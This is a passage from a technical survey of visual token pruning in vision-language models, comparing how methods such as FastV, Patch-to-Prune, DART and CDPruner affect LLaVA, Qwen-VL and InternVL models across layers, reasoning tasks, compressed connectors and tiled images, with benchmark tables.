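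*ViCA* (2026) goes furthest, with LLaVA-1.5 models in which no layer updates the image tokens. The 3B, 7B and 13B versions kept 100.3%, 98.8% and 97.4% of their accuracy with about 16% of the image-related computation. Letting text tokens attend to image tokens in only a few selected layers lowered accuracy by another 1 to 3%. The models were probably trained this way, because ShortV, which needs no training, kept 96.5% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's performance in Luo and colleagues' tests with the image tokens frozen in only 20 of 32 layers.

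### Bypassing the early and late layers

Chowdhury, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision–Language Models*, looked for the layers where image computation matters. Their method, Patch-to-Prune, works as follows:

1. Run the model on 100 examples and average the output of each attention and feed-forward matrix over all image tokens.
2. On 100 other examples, replace the image tokens' outputs with these averages in the first layer, then in the first two layers, and so on, until accuracy falls by more than a set tolerance.
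3. Do the same from the last layer backwards.
4. In ordinary use, skip the computation for image tokens in all the layers that passed, and insert the stored averages.

The image tokens stay in the sequence, and each keeps its own vector for later layers. But in a bypassed layer the averages also replace their keys and values, so the text tokens get the same content from every image token. This test is stricter than freezing, because a layer passes only if the model doesn't need to update the image tokens there or read anything specific from them.

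As Chowdhury and colleagues loosened the tolerance in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the bypassed layers spread inward from both ends of the decoder. Accuracy broke down when the bypassed layers reached the sensitive band, at about layers 14 to 21 of 36, or 39 to 61% of the depth. On average across two Qwen2.5-VL and two LLaVA-NeXT models, a tolerance of 3% removed 55% of the computation and kept 94% of the accuracy.

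The savings again depended on the task. On a test of spatial relations in photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-3B kept its accuracy of 85% with 60% less computation. On TextVQA, the method removed only 17% of the computation, and accuracy still fell from 77.3 to 72.5. On ScienceQA, accuracy fell from 75.2 to 64.8, far more than the 3% tolerance. Chowdhury and colleagues chose the layers using only 100 examples, and they tested the early and late replacements separately before combining them.

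The early-layer part of this result is further evidence that the transfer claim doesn't explain FastV. If text tokens had to take specific information from the image in the first layers, giving them identical averages there would have ruined the answers.

### Where freezing fails

Shi and colleagues compared deleting image tokens in the deep layers with freezing them. OCRBench scores here are out of 1,000.

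| Model | Image tokens in deep layers | GQA | OCRBench | ChartQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Processed as usual | 61.9 | 275 | 18.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Deleted | 54.7 | 52 | 13.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Frozen | 60.9 | 311 | 17.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Processed as usual | 60.7 | 848 | 84.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Deleted | 59.7 | 698 | 75.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Frozen | 41.2 | 117 | 67.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Computation limited to the top 5% | 60.6 | 827 | 83.6 |

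LLaVA-1.5-7B behaves as expected if its deep layers still use the image tokens but the tokens no longer have to be updated. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, freezing the tokens does more harm than deleting them. Shi and colleagues probably did not delete the tokens at the same depth in both models. Their LLaVA scores after deletion match those Luo and colleagues got at layer 16, but deletion in Qwen did far less damage than Luo and colleagues found at that layer, so Shi and colleagues must have intervened at a later layer in Qwen.

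Luo and colleagues found the same exception with ShortV. With 20 frozen layers, LLaVA-1.5-7B kept 96.5% of its performance and Qwen3-VL-8B kept 97.1%, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept only 75.7%. Twenty layers are a larger share of Qwen2.5-VL-7B (71%) than of Qwen3-VL-8B (56%), which may explain part of the gap. Their own method skips the attention update, the feed-forward update or both, depending on which matters less in each layer. With this method, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept 95.0% of its performance while using slightly more computation than with ShortV.

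Older image vectors worked in Qwen2.5-VL-7B when Ghosh and colleagues swapped them in, possibly because the swapped tokens skipped some layers and then received updates again, whereas frozen tokens never do. The later layers of Qwen2.5-VL may add the same component to all image tokens, and text tokens may rely on it when they read them. Patch-to-Prune would preserve this shared component because it inserts the average output. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, inserting averages worked better than inserting zeros, and inserting zeros is closer to freezing. This result fits the explanation, but no study here tests it directly.

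The most widely supported result is that the information horizon comes later for reading text than for general questions. Wu and colleagues found this in LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5, and Fu and colleagues found late horizons for text-heavy tasks in the first two. The only evidence from Qwen3-VL is a single test in which removing image tokens at layer 16 preserved 83% of the POPE score but only 45% of the OCRBench score. Image vectors have settled early just as consistently across families, but this does not show whether the model still needs them. Freezing them in the deep layers has worked in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL but failed in Qwen2.5-VL, so results differ even between two generations of the same family.

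## Long answers and step-by-step reasoning

A model can answer "yes" or "no" after reading the image once, but in a longer answer, each phrase can draw on a different part of the image. A description of a street, for example, may mention a bus, then a shop sign, then a cyclist.

Longer answers also give errors more chances to build up. If pruning leaves each generated token with a 98% chance of matching the full model's output, a ten-token answer matches completely only 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). A larger loss on long answers therefore doesn't prove that the model used the image again while generating the answer.

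### The same images, three kinds of answer

Ghosh and colleagues, who found that image vectors settle early, also tested whether the required output affects how many layers a model needs them for. In LLaVA, Qwen and InternVL models, they deleted all image tokens after a chosen decoder layer and varied that layer. For the same images, the models gave either an option letter, the letter plus the answer text, or a caption.

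Accuracy on single-letter answers fell gradually as the image tokens were removed at earlier layers. It fell much more when the answer was a letter plus text, and caption quality dropped sharply when the tokens were removed early. Captions came close to the full model's only when the image tokens stayed until the later layers. As the removal moved to deeper layers, LLaVA recovered the most and InternVL the least.

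The letter-plus-text score required an exact match, so accumulated errors could explain much of its larger loss. Accumulated errors are a weaker explanation for the loss on captions, which the study scored mainly by similarity of meaning. The sizes of the losses can't be compared, because guessing earns points on multiple-choice questions but not on captions.

Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned shortened versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reproduce the full models' outputs. Captions recovered substantially after most cuts, but answers to open questions about charts recovered much less. A decoder can evidently learn to caption with less image processing, but exact values are harder to recover.

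The same two models also answered questions from M3CoT, a benchmark for multi-step reasoning, by writing a summary, a caption, the reasoning and a conclusion. Removing the image tokens from the later layers changed the caption most, followed by the reasoning and then the summary. The final answer often stayed the same even when the explanation changed, which could mean that the answer didn't depend on the explanation or that the model could guess it from the question. When the tokens were removed at an early layer, direct answers held up better than answers that followed written reasoning, so reasoning did not make up for the lost image processing.

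### Reasoning with a third of the image tokens

*Why and When Visual Token Pruning Fails?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared short questions with reasoning problems on two newer models. The short questions came from ScienceQA, TextVQA and GQA, and the reasoning problems from MathVerse, WeMath and DynaMath (mathematics with diagrams), LogicVista (visual puzzles) and MMMU-Pro. The table gives relative scores with 33.3% of the image tokens kept. The last column shows the effect of a remedy that restores deleted tokens during the answer.

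| Model | Method | Short questions | Reasoning | Reasoning with re-selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | FastV | 94.3% | 55.7% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | DivPrune | 91.2% | 55.2% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | VisionZip | 96.5% | 60.4% | 81.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | FastV | 87.1% | 56.7% | 92.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | DivPrune | 89.2% | 63.6% | 90.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | VisionZip | 88.7% | 59.5% | 87.8% |

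All three methods fail on reasoning, including DivPrune, which doesn't use attention, so FastV's position bias can't be the main cause. FastV's relative score on reasoning fell to 45.2% for Qwen3-VL-4B and 49.4% for InternVL3.5-8B when it kept 22.2% of the image tokens.

Unfinished answers may account for part of Qwen's loss. Kim and colleagues stopped every answer at 4,096 tokens. FastV lengthened Qwen3-VL-4B's average MathVerse answer from 2,419 to 2,932 tokens, so more answers may have reached that limit. InternVL3.5-8B's answers shortened from 377 to 297 tokens, yet its MathVerse score fell from 42.0 to 21.6.

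### When step three needs another part of the diagram

Kim and colleagues propose that this happens because the relevant part of the image changes as the answer progresses. Suppose a diagram shows two right triangles that share the side AC. On the left, triangle ABC has its right angle at B, with "3" printed beside AB and "4" beside BC. On the right, triangle ACD has its right angle at C, with "12" beside CD. The question is how long AD is.

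1. The model reads 3 and 4 from the left of the diagram.
2. It calculates AC = √(3² + 4²) = 5, which requires no further look at the image.
3. It reads 12 from the right of the diagram.
4. It calculates AD = √(5² + 12²) = 13.

FastV chooses which image tokens to keep before the first step. If the last prompt token attends mostly to the left triangle, FastV may delete the patches that show "12", and the model then has to guess at step 3. By that step, the model no longer needs the surviving patches, because the 3 and the 4 are already in the text. A fixed selection could still work if it included the labels of both triangles.

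Kim and colleagues show a similar failure at the end of an answer. With FastV, the model solved a math problem correctly but chose the wrong option because it misread the answer labels in the image.

To measure such shifts, they compared how attention was spread over the image tokens at the end of the prompt (a₀) and at each generated token l (aₗ):

sₗ = (a₀ · aₗ) / (|a₀| |aₗ|)

Each drop in this similarity below 0.7 counted as a shift. Most ScienceQA answers had few shifts or none, while MathVerse answers typically had two or more. Length alone doesn't explain the difference, because MathVerse answers of up to 512 tokens had more shifts than ScienceQA answers of over 2,048.

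FastV also failed more often on problems with more shifts. This correlation is weak evidence that the shifts cause the failures, since problems with more shifts are probably harder, and any disruption may cause more failures on hard problems. Restoring the removed tokens while the model is answering is a better test.

### Choosing the tokens again

Kim and colleagues' remedy keeps the deleted tokens in reserve. When the similarity falls below 0.75, it ranks all image tokens by the attention they receive from the token being generated and adds the highest-ranked ones to the original selection. After 20 more generated tokens, it returns to the original selection.

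| Image tokens available | Qwen3-VL-4B, MathVerse | InternVL3.5-8B, MathVerse |
|---|---|---|
| All | 61.3 | 42.0 |
| FastV's fixed third | 32.2 | 21.6 |
| Re-selection at random moments | 37.7 | 31.1 |
| Re-selection at detected shifts | 52.5 | 40.2 |
| All tokens restored at detected shifts | 53.0 | 41.0 |

Re-selecting image tokens at detected shifts recovered 70% of the loss in Qwen3-VL-4B and 91% in InternVL3.5-8B. Re-selecting equally often at random moments recovered only 19% and 47%, so the timing matters, which supports the proposed cause. Restoring every image token at the shifts recovered hardly any more, so the rest of Qwen's loss must arise between the shifts or while the model processes the prompt.

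*VisionPulse* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same contrast in Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, a version trained to reason at length. Using FastV to keep the same 5% of the image tokens for the whole answer lowered the average score over seven benchmarks from 72.7 to 35.7 and made the answers 30% longer. Choosing a new set of up to 5% for each generated token kept the average at 71.4 and made the answers 11% shorter.

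The result shows that this model needs particular image tokens in the second half of its decoder, and needs different ones at different steps. It doesn't show that 5% of the image is enough for reasoning, because both methods pruned only from layer 17 of 36 onward, and the earlier layers still had every image token.

Xu and colleagues also note that a reasoning model often begins with a word such as "So" and pays little attention to the image while preparing to write it. The initial ranking, made at that point, may then be uninformative even if the relevant region never changes. That could add to FastV's losses, but it can't explain why DivPrune, which doesn't rank by attention, failed in the tests by Kim and colleagues.

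### Removing the image partway through an answer

Reasoning can also reduce the need for the image, because each fact the model writes down becomes available as text. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this with QVQ-72B-Preview, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, in *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*. They let the model reason normally, kept the first part of its text, and had it finish from there without the image. On mathematical questions that it couldn't answer from the text alone, removing the image halfway lowered the score from 43.1 to 40.9. Removing it early lowered the score by about 20%.

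In *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, Sammani and Deligiannis deleted all image tokens after the model had generated a set number of tokens. In separate runs, they deleted the image tokens from the last layers for the entire answer.

| Model and benchmark | No deletion | After 50 generated tokens | After 100 | After 200 | Last 10 layers | Last 15 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
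| Qwen3-VL-8B, WeMath | 72.3 | 64.6 | 69.9 | 71.7 | 70.5 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, LogicVista | 50.9 | 34.4 | 42.9 | 49.1 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, WeMath | 72.0 | 64.8 | 69.0 | 70.8 | 69.8 | 59.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, LogicVista | 46.2 | 37.1 | 44.4 | 45.1 | 41.7 | 33.3 |

The small losses from deletion after 200 tokens are limited evidence that late deletion is safe, because the prompts asked for brief reasoning and many answers had ended by then. Qwen3-VL-32B's score on LogicVista fell from 51.6 to 47.5 with deletion after 300 tokens. This result is more informative because the deletion still affected at least 28% of the model's answers. In the much longer MathVerse answers that Kim and colleagues studied, attention was still shifting after 60% of the answer.

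The last two columns suggest that reasoning also needs image tokens deep in the decoder. Without them in the last 15 of its 36 layers, Qwen3-VL-8B lost about half its LogicVista score, but only 7% on HallusionBench, which asks yes/no questions. (Guessing would hide part of the loss on HallusionBench.)

Sammani and Deligiannis also found that attention to the image falls as an answer gets longer. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) reports the same decline, but also reports that showing the model the image again at regular intervals improved its reasoning. Low attention late in an answer can therefore mean that the model is failing to use helpful information from the image.

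### Newer models or harder tasks?

Kim and colleagues found that the task matters within Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, but they tested no LLaVA model, so their results don't show whether LLaVA-1.5 would fail in the same way. Their reasoning problems also often use diagrams with small labels, so answer length is not the only difference from the short questions. Ghosh and colleagues avoided this problem in their M3CoT experiment by comparing direct and reasoned answers to the same questions. Reasoned answers were more fragile in both LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which suggests that the effect is not confined to newer models. However, they deleted all image tokens at a chosen layer, whereas FastV keeps some of them.

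FastV harms LLaVA-1.5-7B's longer replies. *Beyond Correlation* (2026) reports that with 128 image tokens left, the model kept 86% of its score on the conversational test MM-Vet, compared with an average of 93% over ten benchmarks. With 64 tokens left, it kept 60% on MM-Vet and 41% on the yes/no test POPE, so FastV can lower scores even more on a test with short answers. In an example conversation from *Spectral Evolution-Guided Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), LLaVA-1.5-7B with 192 tokens misread a sign saying "Pub" as "Drink".

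The closest comparison of pruning across families uses captions. *Vision Token Pruning via Query-Vision Interaction Decomposition* (2026) tested an existing method, V²Drop, and its own method, QViD, on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. QViD identifies the main patterns in how the question's queries match the image's keys, and keeps the image tokens that contribute most to those patterns. The table gives relative CIDEr scores.

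| Image tokens kept | Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | V²Drop | 92% | 58% |
| 33.3% | QViD | 95% | 94% |
| 22.2% | V²Drop | 86% | 57% |
| 22.2% | QViD | 89% | 90% |

V²Drop must be choosing tokens poorly in Qwen2-VL. With V²Drop, Qwen2-VL appears to need far more of its image tokens for captions than LLaVA-1.5 does, but with QViD the difference disappears. Poor token selection could also explain some failures on reasoning, but results on one-sentence captions can't show whether it does.

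Training a model to reason at length has no consistent effect on these failures. With FastV, Qwen3-VL-4B kept 53% of its MathVerse score and its Thinking version kept 55%. The corresponding figures for InternVL3.5-8B were 51% and 39%.

A direct test would give LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL the same questions at the same pruning ratio, once with a direct answer and once with written steps. It should count only questions that the full model answers correctly both ways and gets wrong without the image. If pruning does more harm with written steps, and the increase is similar in both models, the task is the cause. If the harm increases only in Qwen3-VL, the cause is something about the newer model. The questions would have to be easy enough for LLaVA-1.5 but still require several parts of the image, such as a question asking for the sum of two large numbers printed in opposite corners.

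## Connectors that compress the image before the decoder

LLaVA-1.5's connector outputs one token for every image patch, but the connectors in many newer models combine several patches into each token, so less redundancy reaches the decoder. Pruning these models removes tokens from an already compressed sequence, which could explain why some of them lose more performance than LLaVA-1.5 does.

### Three ways to shorten the sequence

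A Q-Former ("querying transformer") is a small network between the vision encoder and the decoder. It starts from a fixed list of vectors called queries, which it learns in training and uses for every image. *BLIP-2* (2023), which introduced the design, used 32 queries of 768 numbers each, and InstructBLIP kept that number. An image passes through InstructBLIP in four steps:

1. The vision encoder turns the 224-pixel image into 256 patch vectors.
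2. The 32 queries exchange information with one another through self-attention.
3. In every second block of the Q-Former, the queries also read the patches through cross-attention. Query i receives Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is the value vector of patch j. The weights αᵢⱼ sum to 1 over all patches and depend on how well the query matches each patch's key.
4. A linear layer converts the 32 results to the decoder's width, and they enter the sequence ahead of the text, as Vo describes.

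InstructBLIP also gives the user's instruction to the Q-Former. Its image tokens can therefore depend on the question, which is impossible in LLaVA-1.5.

The first Qwen-VL has a simpler connector of this kind, called a resampler. It is a single cross-attention layer with 256 learned queries, which compresses the 1,024 patches of a 448-pixel image into 256 tokens.

InternVL and the later Qwen models compress the image without queries. Their connectors join the vectors of each two-by-two block of neighbouring patches end to end, and an MLP converts the result into one image token. InternVL's developers call the joining step pixel unshuffle, and the Qwen team calls it patch merging. Joining the vectors loses no information, but the MLP may lose detail because it has to fit four patches into one decoder vector. A method that prunes before this step must avoid splitting the blocks, so *POINTS-Long*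 (2026) keeps or deletes each block as a unit.

The table compares how much the connectors compress the image. For Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, it uses the image sizes from *Beyond Attention or Similarity* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced CDPruner.

| Model | Connector | Patches | Image tokens | Patches per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | MLP | 576 | 576 | 1 |
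| InstructBLIP | Q-Former | 256 | 32 | 8 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | Resampler | 1,024 | 256 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 1,008 × 1,008 pixels | Patch merging | 5,184 | 1,296 | 4 |
| InternVL3, 896 × 896 pixels | Pixel unshuffle | 5,120 | 1,280 | 4 |

### Is any redundancy left?

In LLaVA-1.5, four neighbouring patches of blue sky become four nearly identical tokens, so deleting three of them loses little information. A connector that merges every four patches into one token represents the same block of sky with a single token. Deleting 75% of the merged tokens leaves one for every 16 patches, so whole blocks disappear. If neighbouring patches were the only source of redundancy, a model with merged tokens would start with about as little redundancy as LLaVA-1.5 has after losing 75% of its tokens.

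Merging still leaves some redundancy. Cho and colleagues ran their slow search for good token selections on the connector's output. On a set of 180 images, the model kept 96% of its full score with the best fifth of the tokens. When they removed practice questions that overlapped with the test questions, it still kept 91%, compared with 83% for the strongest ordinary pruning method.

That leaves a weaker hypothesis, that compressed models have less redundancy and therefore lose more at the same pruning ratio.

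### FastV on InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL-Chat

Chen and colleagues tested this hypothesis first, though only in passing. They deleted half of the image tokens in two 13-billion-parameter models that use Vicuna as their decoder.

| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5, all tokens | LLaVA-1.5, K = 2 | InstructBLIP, all tokens | InstructBLIP, K = 2 | InstructBLIP, K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D | 59.5 | 59.0 | 45.5 | 43.1 | 44.4 |
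| ScienceQA | 73.0 | 73.2 | 61.2 | 61.2 | 62.3 |
| SEED-Bench | 68.2 | 68.0 | 52.1 | 50.4 | 51.7 |
| MM-Vet | 30.6 | 31.3 | 24.2 | 22.2 | 23.5 |
| MME | 1,828 | 1,850 | 1,144 | 1,130 | 1,141 |

With FastV, the average relative score is 100.5% for LLaVA-1.5. For InstructBLIP, it is 96.4% with pruning after layer 2 and 99.1% with pruning after layer 5. Chen and colleagues think InstructBLIP's Q-Former has already lost information by reducing the number of tokens, so FastV needs milder settings to limit further loss.

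The recovery at layer 5 doesn't fit that explanation well. Both settings leave InstructBLIP with only 16 image tokens. If the other 16 held information that the answers needed, deleting them three layers later should still lower the scores, unless the text had already taken up that information. But in patching experiments on the 7-billion-parameter InstructBLIP, Wang and colleagues found that most of this transfer happens between layers 6 and 15. More likely, attention ranks the tokens better at layer 5. The differences are also small, since the two points lost on MM-Vet amount to about four of its 218 questions.

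Qwen-VL-Chat gives the opposite result. The last two columns show relative scores with 90% of the image tokens deleted after layer 2.

| Benchmark | Qwen-VL-Chat, all tokens | 50% deleted | 75% deleted | 90% deleted | Qwen-VL-Chat, relative | LLaVA-1.5-7B, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nocaps | 94.9 | 94.4 | 90.5 | 81.9 | 86% | 72% |
| Flickr30k | 72.5 | 71.4 | 67.0 | 61.5 | 85% | 64% |
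| A-OKVQA | 75.6 | 75.3 | 75.1 | 68.5 | 91% | 91% |
| MMMU | 35.8 | 35.6 | 35.3 | 35.3 | 99% | 101% |
| Average | 69.7 | 69.2 | 67.0 | 61.7 | 89% | 79% |

At this ratio, Qwen-VL-Chat keeps about 26 image tokens and loses 8.0 points on average, while LLaVA-1.5-7B keeps 58 and loses 14.6. If compressed models tolerated less pruning, Qwen-VL-Chat would lose more than LLaVA-1.5-7B.

Qwen-VL-Chat's whole advantage over LLaVA-1.5-7B comes from captioning, and it may reflect how FastV works more than how redundant the image tokens are. Pruning LLaVA-1.5-7B one layer later raises its average slightly above Qwen-VL-Chat's 61.7. Chen and colleagues pruned Qwen-VL-Chat only after layer 2, so we don't know whether it would gain as much from later pruning.

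### Tokens without a place in the image

A difference in what the tokens represent could also explain the captioning result. Each of LLaVA-1.5's image tokens belongs to a fixed patch, but the output of a query can combine patches from anywhere, and the same query may pick out a dog in one photo and a fence in the next. (Qwen-VL's resampler uses two-dimensional position codes when it matches queries to patches, which may tie each query loosely to a region.)

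If FastV favours the last tokens in the sequence, it keeps the bottom of the picture in LLaVA-1.5. In a query-based model, the same preference would keep the highest-numbered queries, which together may still cover the whole scene, as captioning requires.

Other findings about position also change meaning when neighbouring tokens come from neighbouring queries. Choosing evenly spaced tokens, or the best token in each window, then doesn't guarantee even coverage of the image. Keeping the original position numbers preserves the order of the queries but not the layout of the image. Methods that compare the tokens' vectors, such as DivPrune, still make sense. Merged tokens, however, each stand for a fixed block of the image, so spatial methods work on them as they do on LLaVA-1.5's patches, but on a coarser grid.

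Query outputs can also repeat one another. Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DeCo*, traced what each query contributes to a caption by combining attention weights with gradients across layers. This gave them one matrix linking generated words to queries and another linking queries to patches:

R(words → patches) = R(words → queries) × R(queries → patches)

They applied this to a Q-Former that reduced 576 patches to 64 tokens. In a photo of several remote controls, two queries had nearly identical maps, both centred on the same panel of the same remote. Meanwhile, the queries lost the detail of the purple and red buttons on one remote, and the model looked for them in the wrong place.

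A connector can therefore lose information and still pass on duplicates, so the hypothesis can't assume that fewer tokens mean less redundancy. However, Yao and colleagues show this only in example images and don't report how often queries repeat. Two queries that attend to the same patches may also extract different information from them. Their Q-Former had two layers and was trained on LLaVA-1.5's data, about 1.2 million examples, while they put Qwen-VL's pretraining data at 1.4 billion. A connector trained on that much data may produce fewer duplicates.

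### Pruning newer compressed models

Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 lose more performance from pruning than the LLaVA models do, and suggested that the likely reason is built-in compression such as pixel unshuffle. When CDPruner left about a fifth of the image tokens, both newer models kept 93% of their performance, compared with 99% for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

These averages come from different benchmarks. The newer models lost the most on ChartQA and OCRBench, which Zhang and colleagues did not run on LLaVA-1.5. On the English version of MMBench, which was used for all three models, InternVL3-8B kept 99.5% of its score, Qwen2.5-VL-7B 97.7% and LLaVA-1.5-7B 97.5%. So the newer models' extra sensitivity may come from the chart and text tasks rather than from the connector.

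CDPruner also works differently in the newer models. For LLaVA-1.5, it measures a patch's relevance to the question with CLIP's text encoder. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 have no matching text encoder, so CDPruner compares each image token with the average of the decoder's word vectors for the question. If this measures relevance less accurately, part of the loss comes from which tokens CDPruner keeps.

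In *Stop Looking for "Important Tokens" in Multimodal Language Models*, Wen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested MiniCPM-V 2.6, which compresses images more heavily. Its resampler turns each image tile into 64 tokens, about one for every 16 patches. They compared FastV with their own similarity-based method, DART. The table shows average relative scores on the seven benchmarks used for all three models.

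| Model | Patches per token | FastV, 33% left | DART, 33% left | FastV, 11% left | DART, 11% left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1 | 90% | 98% | 74% | 93% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 4 | 94% | 97% | 84% | 88% |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | About 16 | 89% | 93% | 68% | 76% |

With DART, the losses grow with how much the connector compresses the image, as the hypothesis predicts. With FastV, LLaVA-1.5 loses more than Qwen2-VL, so results from FastV alone would suggest that merging patches makes a model more robust. The position bias probably explains much of this reversal, since it strongly affects LLaVA-1.5 and DART does not rank tokens by attention.

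Wen and colleagues attribute the weaker results on Qwen2-VL and MiniCPM-V to their denser tokens, since deleting each one removes more information. TextVQA, which tests reading text in images, exaggerates the differences between models because LLaVA-1.5's prompts probably included machine-read text. The models still rank in the same order without TextVQA. With 11% of the tokens left, DART preserves 93% of LLaVA-1.5's performance, 90% of Qwen2-VL's and 78% of MiniCPM-V's. MiniCPM-V also loses more on POPE, which doesn't test reading. Its score falls from 83.2 to 58.0, while LLaVA-1.5's falls from 85.9 to 73.9.

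This is the best evidence for the weaker hypothesis, but it rests on three models that also differ in their encoders, decoders and training.

### Changing only the connector

Yao and colleagues did half of the experiment needed to settle this question. They trained several versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B with the same encoder, decoder, data and training method but different connectors. One version averages each two-by-two block of patches. Another uses a C-Abstractor, which combines averaging with convolutional layers.

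| Connector | Image tokens | POPE | GQA | TextVQA | RefCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 576 | 86.8 | 56.5 | 58.4 | 46.9 |
| Averaging | 144 | 85.9 | 54.1 | 56.2 | 43.4 |
| C-Abstractor | 144 | 84.5 | 52.6 | 55.9 | 40.6 |
| Q-Former | 144 | 79.0 | 48.6 | 50.7 | 15.1 |

The model that averages patches keeps 93% of the uncompressed model's RefCOCO score with a quarter of the tokens. Neighbouring patches are thus highly redundant even for localization, provided that the decoder trains on the compressed tokens. The Q-Former version uses the same number of tokens but keeps only 32% of the score. Yao and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of spatial layout, though they note that the choice of connector tends to matter less when training data are abundant.

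They pruned none of these models, so their results don't show whether compression makes a model more sensitive to pruning. A controlled test would delete the same share of image tokens from each of the same trained versions, after the same layer, using random pruning, FastV and a diversity-based method. If the averaging model lost a clearly larger share of its score than the uncompressed one, compression would be the cause, because nothing else differs. If both lost about the same share, the sensitivity of Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 would have to come from their benchmarks, their training or another part of their design.

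The test should also compare the models with equal numbers of tokens left, such as 36. Deleting 75% leaves the averaging model with 36 tokens and the uncompressed model with 144, so a larger loss at the same ratio could be due to having fewer tokens left. Localization would be a poor measure for the Q-Former version, because its score is only 15.1 before any deletion and can't fall much further.

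## Tiling and dynamic resolution

LLaVA-1.5 shrinks every picture to 336 by 336 pixels, so small print is lost before any pruning begins. Newer models use more image tokens for larger pictures. The extra tokens may add redundancy, but they also preserve details that LLaVA-1.5 loses. As a result, the same pruning ratio leaves more tokens for a larger picture.

### One page in three models

LLaVA-NeXT divides an image into crops using a grid that suits the image's shape. *Global Compression Commander* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the possible grids as two by two crops, or a single row or column of two to four. For a grid a crops wide and b crops high, the software scales the image to fit within 336a by 336b pixels. The crops and an overview of the whole image together produce up to 576 × (1 + ab) tokens, before the software drops those that cover only padding.

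InternVL's tiles and overview each measure 448 by 448 pixels and yield 256 tokens after pixel unshuffle. The maximum number of tiles is adjustable. *CAR* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested InternVL3.5-8B with up to 24 tiles for OCRBench, 12 for ChartQA and 6 for the other benchmarks, so the same model's full sequence could reach 6,400, 3,328 or 1,792 tokens, respectively.

Qwen2.5-VL needs no crops, because each token covers 28 by 28 pixels however large the image is.

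Suppose a scanned page is 1,008 pixels wide and 1,344 high, with lowercase letters 8 pixels tall. LLaVA-1.5 pads the page to a square and shrinks it to a quarter of its width and height, which leaves the letters 2 pixels tall. LLaVA-NeXT halves both sides to fit the two-by-two grid, which leaves them 4 pixels tall. Qwen2.5-VL keeps the page at its original size unless the user has set a smaller maximum.

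| Model | Letter height after scaling | Image tokens | Part of the page per token | Tokens left at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 2 pixels | 576, of which 432 cover the page | 56 × 56 pixels | 144 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 4 pixels | 1,728 from crops, 576 from the overview | 28 × 28 pixels in the crops | 576 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8 pixels | 1,728 | 28 × 28 pixels | 432 |

After losing 75% of its tokens, Qwen2.5-VL still has as many for this page as LLaVA-1.5 has before pruning. But LLaVA-1.5's tokens cover the whole page at low resolution, while Qwen2.5-VL's remaining tokens capture parts of it in detail and leave three-quarters of the page without a token of its own. Either set might be enough to identify the page as an invoice. Qwen2.5-VL can read the invoice number only if pruning keeps the right tokens, and LLaVA-1.5 can't read it even with all of its tokens. Pruning therefore can't lower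 LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on that question, which it could only answer by guessing.

### What breaks when there are several crops

A ranking that favours late tokens can leave entire crops with few tokens. In example images from Liu and colleagues, FastV kept over three times as many tokens from later crops in LLaVA-NeXT as from earlier ones, regardless of their content. When the crops were entered in reverse order, FastV still kept more tokens from those at the end of the sequence.

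Dynamic resolution does not remove position bias. *S²Prune* (Jia, Tang and Yang, 2026) mapped the tokens that FastV keeps in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and found that nearly 58% came from a border region covering about 31% of the image. This bias differs in shape from the one in LLaVA-1.5, and the same correction doesn't fix it, since ranking without RoPE gave a similar preference for the border.

Pruning each crop separately avoids competition between crops but requires a token budget for each one. With equal budgets, a crop of empty sky keeps as many tokens as a crop full of writing. Liu and colleagues compared dropping LLaVA-NeXT-7B's most important crop with dropping its least important one. The difference in performance was 2.4% on average, but over 5% on TextVQA and MM-Vet.

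*HiRED* (Arif, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) applied PruMerge+, which was designed for a single grid, to each crop in turn. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's DocVQA score fell from 73.4 to 44.6, even though 55% of the tokens remained on average. Treating the crops equally can't fully explain the drop, because FasterVLM also does this, yet it kept 89.9% of the full score with 10% of the tokens in tests by Liu and colleagues, while the related PruMerge kept 80.6%. PruMerge and PruMerge+ also merge tokens, which may blur small print.

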